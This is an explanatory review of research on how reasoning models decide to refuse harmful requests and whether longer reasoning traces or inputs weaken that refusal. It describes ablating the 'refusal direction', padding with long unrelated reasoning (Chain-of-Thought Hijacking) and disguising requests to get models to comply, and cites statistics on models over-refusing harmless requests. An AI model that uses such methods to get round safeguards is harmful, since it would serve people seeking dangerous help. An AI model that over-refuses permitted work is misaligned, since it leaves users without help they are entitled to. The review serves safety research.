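# Why safety refusals weaken as reasoning traces and contexts grow longer

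## How a reasoning model comes to refuse a request

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The companies that release these models train them to decline certain requests, such as for help with fraud or building a weapon. A refusal is a final answer that declines the request. Developers have mostly trained and tested this behaviour on short exchanges, but models now work with far more text. Reasoning models, which spread after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, can write pages of reasoning before they answer, and users give models of all types long documents, code and conversations to read. In some experiments models refuse less often as this text grows longer, while in others the refusal rate barely changes.

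### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 40 layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. Researchers call the numbers at any point activations, and write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

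Attention does its work through many heads side by side in each layer. For the token at position $i$, a head compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ for every token $j$ up to that point, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

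Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $v_j$ is the value vector, the content that the head can copy from token $j$. The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of these value vectors. The weights are positive and, for one head at one position, sum to 1. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, although its score is unchanged. This effect is called attention dilution.

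A chat model that does not reason goes straight from the prompt to the answer. The first token it writes already belongs to something like "I'm sorry" or "Sure", so the model must settle on refusal before that token, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace in between. In the notation of *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), the model $\pi$ draws a trace $z$ from the prompt $x$, and then an answer $y$ from both:

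$$z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)$$

The same paper defines safety by the prompt and the answer alone, so an alarming trace that ends in a polite refusal counts as safe. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and the decision to refuse can come at its start, partway through or at its end. The instructions, the input, any earlier turns and the trace make up the context, which is everything the model can attend to at a given moment.

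### How developers train refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful replies, then train the model to imitate those replies. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and the training procedure rewards the better ones. Human raters can judge the replies, or another model can judge them against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes both post-training toward the values in a written constitution and paid workers who select preferred replies.

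OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticizes earlier methods based on written rules for using the rules only to produce training labels, which leaves the model to infer them from examples. OpenAI instead teaches its o-series models the rules directly. The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant safety policy into its instructions, and collect traces that cite the policy. They then delete the policy from the instructions and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy unprompted. Next, they apply reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines a common variant in which a stronger model writes the traces and a weaker one learns to imitate them.

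Many reasoning models that researchers study never had such training. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learned by copying about 800,000 samples from that larger model, have no documented safety training of their own. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went through deliberative alignment. On harmful and borderline prompts, the two distilled models averaged 0.62 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 (flat refusal) to 1 (full compliance), while GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.23. The models also differ in size and origin, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, a distilled model used to study refusal may have hardly learned to refuse.

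OpenAI has since moved away from all-or-nothing refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a limited high-level answer, and a refusal that points to alternatives. The reward is a product, $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ grades helpfulness and $s$ grades safety, each from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a refusal with good alternatives can still get a decent reward. Both grades depend on the prompt and the final answer, so the trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

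### Noticing, deciding and carrying through

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, select a refusal, and carry that choice through to its answer. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. These verbs are shorthand. "Detect", for example, means only that the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that researchers can measure and that affects what the model writes. The network may not have a separate part for each step.

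The best evidence that models recognize harm separately from deciding to refuse comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while activations a few formatting tokens later, at the end of the prompt, group by whether the model goes on to refuse. They then shifted the activations for harmless requests along either the harmfulness pattern or the refusal pattern, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Shifting along the harmfulness pattern changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal pattern mostly left it at "No". In the discussion under a post about the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal, and the authors conceded that the refusal pattern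 may act shallowly, by making refusal wording more likely. That weakens the claim about what the refusal pattern represents, but the two shifts still had different effects. *HARC* (2026) also found that the two patterns separate inside Llama-3.1-8B, most of all in its late layers, and that five model families show a similar structure.

A model can therefore detect harm and comply anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that some adversarial prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. It is less clear what the decision to refuse depends on. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Refusal depended mainly on a narrow harm signal, and about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the activations that carry moral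 content. The causal test covers only one model and 42 pairs of requests, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal drew on moral content more broadly. In GPT-OSS-20B, the model's own reasoning trace could shift the outcome toward or away from refusal.

Carrying a decision to refuse through to the answer is a separate problem mainly for reasoning models, because only they write hundreds or thousands of tokens between the request and the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether it is about to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high through most of the trace and fell sharply just before the answer, while better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The remedy depends on which step fails. Training a model to decline more firmly will not help much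 if it missed the harm in a long text, but if the refusal was lost at the last moment, a correction could use the signal that remains.

### The refusal direction

Much of the evidence about length relies on one measuring device. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a vector $r$. They computed it for every layer and for each formatting token after the instruction, and kept the candidate that best controlled refusal. With $\hat{r}$ for the same vector scaled to length 1, the projection

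$$c = \hat{r}^{\top} x$$

is a single number that measures how far an activation $x$ points along the refusal direction. Subtracting that component removes the direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction at every layer and token made the models refuse harmful requests much less often. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal rather than a single one, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

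In reasoning models, removal works less reliably. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried it on four of them, with one direction computed from the tokens of the trace and another from the tokens at the end of the prompt. On 487 held-out prompts, harmful and borderline, the share that counted as refused fell steeply everywhere:

| Model | Before removal | End-of-prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
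|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, the average compliance score after removing a direction ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Both extremes came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, depending on which of the two directions was removed. Some of the low scores reflect unfinished traces rather than refusals. With the end-of-prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its traces, each of which scored zero, while the finished ones scored high. Removal also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30% in relative terms, a much larger side effect than in chat models.

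Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) got a clearer result with Qwen3-14B in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. So the direction does affect refusal in reasoning models, but how strongly varies with the model and with the tokens used to find the direction. A falling projection onto the direction is good evidence of a weakening refusal signal only where someone has run this kind of check on the same model.

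### Scoring refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the compliance rate is the share that it fulfils. Both depend on who or what does the scoring. Arditi and colleagues searched answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is cheap but cannot tell whether the rest of the answer is harmful, so they added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Many later studies use another language model as judge. In StrongREJECT, the judge that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, the score is

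$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

with refusal marked 0 or 1 and the two quality ratings, given from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. The judge sees the prompt and the answer but not the trace. A vague, useless answer lands near a refusal on this scale, so a study's refusal rate depends partly on where it draws the line; the table above counts everything under 0.4 as refused.

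Judges also make obvious mistakes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that a yes-or-no judge labeled 61 to 70% of replies to harmless, undisguised requests as successful attacks.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests, even if the judge makes no mistakes, so a test should also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the team disguised the text, it refused 99% of each. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. Llama's refusals of disguised requests no longer tracked harm, though it would look slightly safer than Qwen if only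 harmful requests were counted. Similarly, in a study of input length, a steady refusal rate on harmful requests could come from a model that has begun to refuse long inputs in general.

A low over-refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that answers everything will have one. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the low over-refusal of reasoning models without safety training to their tendency to solve whatever they receive, harmful or not. For this reason, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores responses to harmful and harmless requests together. It found that one safety-training method, R2D, often achieved high refusal of harmful requests but also refused many more harmless ones. Developers also report both rates. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable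 replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

### Long traces and long inputs

In this literature, "length" can refer to the model's reasoning trace or to its input. The model writes the trace after reading the request. The trace usually concerns the request, often restates it, and may contain an explicit judgement that it is harmful. A long input contains documents, earlier conversation, or padding (harmless text that experimenters add to increase length). This text can come before the request, after it, or on both sides, and may be unrelated to it. Softmax runs over both trace and input, so either can draw attention away from the request, but only the trace can also contain a reminder of the harm. Results about long traces are therefore weak evidence about long inputs, and vice versa.

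In some experiments, longer deliberation is hard to distinguish from padding. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the traces grew to as much as 47,000 tokens, but the added reasoning concerned an unrelated harmless task, which makes it closer to padding than to deliberation about the request. The "reasoning effort" setting that some products offer doesn't measure trace length either. Under adversarial prompts, GPT-5-mini complied with 72% of 50 harmful requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort, a difference of at most four requests.

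## Do models refuse less when they reason longer?

In a small pilot for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning trace down to a short placeholder, 51% with its natural trace, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long step-by-step reasoning. With 100 requests, chance can move each rate by roughly ten points either way, which is too little to explain gaps of 24 and 29 points. Zhao and colleagues then found that long harmless reasoning could defeat refusal in leading 2025 models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

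The pilot's conditions differ in more than length. The shortest traces came from truncation and the longest from a changed prompt, and an instruction to reason step by step may by itself lead a model to treat a harmful request as a problem to solve. Other researchers have changed the trace but not the prompt, and mostly found smaller effects.

### Cutting traces short and forcing them to continue

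The cleanest way to vary reasoning length is to intervene directly on the trace. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret the words "some" and "or", explains that capping the trace changes only the number of reasoning tokens. Switching reasoning off, or changing the effort level of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, also changes the template or the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message).

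In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested shorter and longer reasoning traces on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. To shorten a trace, they cut it at a fraction of its natural length and made the model answer. To lengthen it, they blocked the token that ends the trace, so the model had to keep reasoning. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

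Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests as their reasoning traces grew longer, up to the point where the traces would naturally end. GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Longer reasoning therefore mostly changed the models' general willingness to answer, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Forcing the traces past their natural end changed little, although compliance should have kept rising if length alone weakened refusal.

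In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of reasoning lengths, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length with a method called budget forcing. If the model reaches its token budget, the method closes the trace and prompts for a final answer. If the model ends its reasoning early, the method adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. Refusal rates for direct harmful requests barely changed across these budgets. Qwen3-8B, for example, stayed at about 70%.

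Longer reasoning did help the same models with other tasks. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored about 35% of the instructions planted in its input at the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% at the largest. The prompt in that test told the model not to follow such instructions, so a longer trace gave it more chances to apply that rule. With harmful requests, the model has to rely on rules it learned in training, and the paper suggests that many of the requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to settle.

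The result for harmful requests reverses if the trace counts as output. When Tong Wu and colleagues scored the traces alone, safety fell by 20 to 40 points as the budget grew. They explain this with a simple bound. Suppose that every token has at least some small probability $p$ of being unsafe, whatever came before it. The probability that at least one unsafe token appears in a trace of length $L$ is then

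$$\Pr[\text{unsafe token in trace}] \ge 1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The increase matters where users can read the trace or where a model acts through tools while it reasons. A model can write something alarming in its trace and then refuse, so the increase doesn't imply that the final answer becomes less safe.

In an older experiment, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the DeepSeek-R1 models were safer with either shorter or longer traces than with their default ones, which fits neither steady decay nor a flat line. The team tested an empty trace, a one-line trace that dismissed the need to think, and a trace extended until the model had tried to stop ten times or had written 10,000 tokens. The empty trace worked best, but part of its advantage may come from the scoring, because the safety measures covered the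 trace and answer together and an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe. On one of the two test sets, 22% of ordinary responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. The scoring doesn't explain why forced extension helped. The team suspects that the extra reasoning let the models reconsider unsafe steps, but the later budget-forcing study also used "Wait" to extend traces and found no such gain in refusals.

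### Turning reasoning off altogether

Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this on AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt harmful requests, using both the plain requests and three kinds of disguise. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. "On" means reasoning with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

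| Requests | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | GLM-4.6, off | GLM-4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Disguise A | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| Disguise B | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Disguise C | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, the drop on plain requests is a single request, but under disguise A it is 35 points. A plausible reason is that a model without a reasoning trace often fails to decode a disguised request and declines by default, while a reasoning model works out what the text means and then answers it. The study has no matching set of disguised harmless requests, which would show how many of the refusals without reasoning occurred because the request was harmful. The study also compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, but these models were trained separately, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

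The near-perfect scores on plain requests also depend on AdvBench being easy. Its requests are so blatant that a model's tendency to refuse could weaken considerably without changing any answers. Ri and colleagues tested the same Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and found 12% compliance on AdvBench but 57% on HarmBench, the source of the s1-32B pilot's requests. Their scoring is stricter, since it counts an answer as compliance unless a panel of classifiers labels it a refusal. Even so, the gap between the two sets suggests that the pilot's requests left s1-32B much closer to the line between refusing and complying, where a change in the prompt or the trace can change whether it refuses.

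Results on harder requests mostly agree with the table's rows for disguised requests. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in three Qwen3 models and gave them 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. Reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B model. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) tested nine models with adversarial prompts and found that they nearly always failed more often with reasoning on.

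These are averages, and most individual outcomes do not change. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. The two matched for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning, Qwen, Olmo and Phi shifted toward answering and GPT-OSS-20B shifted toward refusing, as they had when the team varied the length of the trace.

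In the most recent evidence, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested eight 2026 models on 768 requests, with reasoning off and at two effort levels. Most of the requests ask for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, and the rest are controls that models often refuse for other reasons. Reasoning cut the odds of refusal to 0.31 times their value with reasoning off at the first effort level, and to 0.21 times at the second. A model that refused one request in four without reasoning would refuse about one in fifteen at the second level.

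Models varied widely around that average. In xAI's Grok 4.3, refusal of requests to take power from others fell by 41 points, while the rates for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra changed by a point or less. Gemini's rate could hardly fall, since it refused only about 1% of power-related requests to begin with. An assistant could also reasonably help with many of these requests, so a lower refusal rate may mean that reasoning removed needless refusals. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning makes some models more willing to answer than that it makes them less safe.

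Reasoning can also change the form of a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four models' refusals with and without reasoning and found that the frequency of features such as apologies or ethical arguments differed by only 2 percentage points on average. Qwen3-32B changed more. With reasoning, its bare refusals fell from 18% to 9%, and refusals on ethical grounds rose from 75% to 83%.

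### Asking for more reasoning

A prompt that asks for more reasoning changes both the amount of reasoning and the wording of the prompt, as in the pilot. A second experiment by Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues provides a rough way to separate the two effects. They left built-in reasoning off and used the prompt to ask the models to reason at length. All five models still refused more than 98% of the plain requests. Under disguise A, however, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 92.3% to 29.0%, far below the 57.4% it had with its built-in reasoning. The two lower rates should be closer if only reasoning mattered, so the prompt's wording probably caused part of the drop. The effect also varied sharply by disguise. Llama-2-7B, an older chat model, fell from 80.2% to 36.5% under disguise C but refused everything under disguise A, with or without the request to reason.

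Asking a model to reason for a particular length does not reliably produce that length either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning on school mathematics problems to a set number of tokens. The model used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. The problem determined the length more than the instruction did, so a study that varies only the instruction needs to report the actual trace lengths.

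### Effort settings

Commercial models usually offer an effort setting instead of direct control over the trace, and that setting may only loosely control the trace's length. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias, tested GPT-5.1 with requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, using a service that converts them into effort levels. The model used 116 to 118 tokens at all three. In the same study, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's traces exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling.

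This limits what we can conclude from the GPT-5-mini test by Zhao and colleagues, in which compliance differed by at most eight points between effort levels. Zhao and colleagues note that OpenAI does not specify how far the effort setting controls the length of the visible trace. With 50 requests per setting, the test could also have missed a real difference of ten points in either direction. The results don't support a steady trend with effort, and they provide little evidence about the effect of length.

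Two larger experiments found that more reasoning effort improves safety. In the first, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI varied and measured how much computation the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models spent on reasoning. In one test, they combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known adversarial techniques and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. Safety rose almost continuously as the models reasoned more.

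They also had 40 people try to jailbreak o1-preview at five effort levels, without telling them which level they faced. The team then tried the prompts that had succeeded at one level at the others.

| Effort level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

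More reasoning helps, but unevenly. Attackers needed about as many attempts at level 4 as at level 2, and prompts from other levels worked about equally well at levels 3 to 5. More reasoning did not help against an automated attacker that rewrote harmful requests and succeeded within a few attempts at every level. OpenAI's researchers attribute this more to the grading than to the model, because many rewrites removed the harmful intent, so answering them may not have broken any policy. They argue that extra reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but cannot make a vague rule clear, which matches what Tong Wu's group found with planted instructions.

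The second experiment used harmful aims that the model had to piece together from fragments of its input. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B this way in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* With no padding around the fragments, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. In inputs of 64,000 tokens, it rose from 12% to 40% and 63%. "Safe" here means anything short of full compliance, so the figures include some partial or failed answers, not only refusals.

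In the team's analysis of GPT-OSS-20B with 16,000 tokens of input, most of the improvement came from the model recognizing harm more often. As reasoning effort rose, the share of responses in which the model pieced together the aim but did not recognize it as harmful fell from 72.7% to 21.7% and then to 13.0%. The share in which it gave a warning but complied anyway fell only from 20.3% to 10.0%. Harm is easier to recognize when a request states its aim openly, which may be why longer reasoning helped so little with direct requests under budget forcing.

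However, the traces in this analysis were short, averaging 311 characters at low effort, 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high. At about four characters per token, the longest average is roughly 1,000 tokens, a small fraction of the largest budget that Tong Wu's group imposed. The experiment shows that reasoning too little about a request that needs working out leads to worse results. It doesn't show whether 10,000 more tokens would help, and the gain was already shrinking between medium and high effort.

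All the models that became safer in these two experiments came from OpenAI, as did GPT-OSS-20B, the one model in Ri and colleagues' study that refused more when it reasoned longer. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to recall and apply safety rules in the trace, so a longer trace gives them more opportunity to do so. Many other open models learned to reason mainly by solving problems, and they may use a longer trace to keep working on the problem. This difference in training would account for much of the disagreement between studies, but nobody has tested it by training one model both ways and varying the trace length. The gain may also come partly from general caution, since longer reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

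### Long traces as a symptom

Several studies examined failures without varying trace length and found long traces among them. Yang lists excessively long reasoning as a sign of successful attacks, and Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses from reasoning models tend to be longer than safe ones. This pattern would appear even if length had no effect on refusal. Refusing takes little further reasoning, so the trace can end early, whereas complying requires planning and writing an answer. Difficult or disguised requests also produce longer traces and are harder to refuse correctly.

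In OpenAI's data, attacks generally succeeded less often at higher levels of reasoning effort. Within every level but the lowest, however, they succeeded more often in the longest 5% of traces than in traces of median length. Zaremba and colleagues describe these outliers as unproductive loops. The correlation within a single level could therefore mislead someone into concluding that reasoning weakens refusal. The comparison between levels is a better guide to what happens when a developer gives a model more time, because only that comparison involves a deliberate change in reasoning effort.

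A trace's content may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) classified each sentence in the reasoning traces of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, as related to safety or not. On a set of harmful requests, some of them adversarial, traces averaged 743 tokens and half of the attacks succeeded. Safety-related reasoning made up 27.9% of the trace when the model refused and 15.7% when it complied. This too is a correlation, since a model on its way to refusing will naturally write more about safety. But it fits the experiments in which extra length helped only when the model used it to identify the harm or apply a rule.

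## Where in the trace the decision to refuse is made or lost

Four studies have looked inside the reasoning trace, and none found a clear pattern of refusal weakening steadily as the trace grows. Depending on the study, the opening sentence settles whether the model refuses, the first token already predicts it, or a refusal that seemed secure disappears in the last few tokens. All four tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the small distilled models described earlier, so differences between models cannot explain all of the disagreement.

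### Resampling the trace sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues first checked that the trace affects the outcome. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and scored each answer with StrongREJECT, where 0 means refusal. They then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the standard deviation of the five scores from each trace.

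Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer after trace A scores 0 while every answer after trace B scores 1. Within each trace the standard deviation is 0, but across all the answers it is 0.5. The gap means that the outcome depends on which trace the model happened to write. If the model had settled the matter before it began to reason, the two figures would be close. These are the averages over all prompts:

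| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers that share a trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the gap comes from how the standard deviations are calculated. If one answer in 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.20 across all 25 answers but averages 0.08 within five groups of five, regardless of the trace's influence. This could account for some of the halving in the DeepSeek models, but it can't account for the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B, where a finished trace almost determines the answer.

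The team used sentence-level resampling to find where in the trace the outcome is decided. They kept the first sentence of a trace, let the model write everything after it ten times, and scored the ten answers. Then they kept the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The outcome is settled once the text kept so far leads to the same result all ten times. The team ran this on 32 prompts per model, drawn from those where different traces reliably led to opposite outcomes.

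In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes narrowed sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it narrowed gradually over the whole trace.

The distilled model's compliance often depended on whether its opening sentence described the request as someone else's question or adopted it as the model's own goal. The team forced particular openings on the model and sampled 15 completions of each. Across the six prompts they document, every opening that described somebody asking for the harmful content had an average score of 0.07 or less. Openings that adopted the task averaged between 0.18 and 0.99, so they made compliance possible but did not guarantee it. The same sentences had similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where those describing someone else's question averaged at most 0.15 and those adopting the task averaged at least 0.51.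 Both models may have learned the same associations from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but the team did not test the sentences on it.

On these prompts, a single sentence usually commits the distilled model to refusing or complying, so a long trace has little opportunity to weaken refusal gradually. GPT-OSS-20B stays undecided for longer, as a theory of gradual decay requires, but some of its traces settle on refusal and others on compliance, whereas decay should move them all toward compliance. This difference between the models may come from their training, because GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety rules while the distilled model only imitated finished traces. It may also come from size, since GPT-OSS-20B has 20 billion parameters and the distilled model has 8 billion.

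### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues looked for the decision even earlier. They trained a probe to predict, from the last-layer activation at the first token of the trace, whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 across four models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen request that ends in refusal higher than a randomly chosen one that ends in compliance. When the team converted the scores into yes-or-no predictions, the mean of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliances was 76 to 88%.

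Probes at twenty points along the prompt predicted little until near its end, where their accuracy rose sharply. The signal therefore forms as the model finishes reading the request, before it writes anything.

The probe can predict well from the first token even if that token doesn't fix the outcome of every trace. Two traces that follow the same prompt and begin with the same word have identical activations at that word, so the probe gives them the same prediction. Its success comes from differences between prompts, many of which lead to the same outcome almost every time. For the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, the outcome still depends on the sentence that comes next.

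The study's control is also narrow. A classifier given only the text of the first token did no better than chance in most models, but in Olmo-3-7B-Think it scored exactly 0.500, as it would if every trace began with the same word. A stronger control would test how well the wording of the prompt predicts refusal without using activations.

A second experiment tested how firmly the early part of the trace holds the outcome. For each prompt, the team sampled eight traces, cut each at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and generated eight final answers from every cut. If a share $q$ of those answers are refusals, their disagreement is

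$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Seven refusals out of eight give 0.44. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model at the 20% cut, and it fell further at later cuts. Coin tosses would average 0.875.

Low disagreement at each cut doesn't prove that the outcome stays the same from one cut to the next. A trace that led reliably to refusal at 20% and reliably to compliance at 80% would show no disagreement at either point. The study's comparisons of short, long and absent traces, described earlier, suggest that such reversals happen for a minority of requests. In three of the four models, compliance rose slowly as traces grew longer. This is the closest evidence of gradual decay in these data, but compliance with harmless requests also rose, and the increase levelled off past the traces' natural end.

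### The U-shaped separation curve

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart refusal and compliance lie in the model's activations at each point in the trace:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ is the average activation at relative position $t$ in traces that end in refusal, $\mu_C(t)$ is the same average for traces that end in compliance, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. If the averages differ by 2 and the variance is 4, $J$ equals 1. If the variance grows to 16 and the averages don't change, $J$ falls to 0.25.

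The curve is U-shaped, starting high at the first token, falling through the body of the trace and rising again at the end. All four main models showed this shape, as did five others, including two distilled from DeepSeek models.

The dip probably occurs because traces differ most in their middles. Nearly all traces open and close with similar tokens, but halfway through, one may be discussing the law and another listing materials. That variety raises the denominator even if the information about refusal is intact. It is less likely that the refusal signal fades and then recovers, because answers generated from the middle of a trace still mostly agree with one another, so the outcome is still settled there.

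### Deliberation that changes nothing

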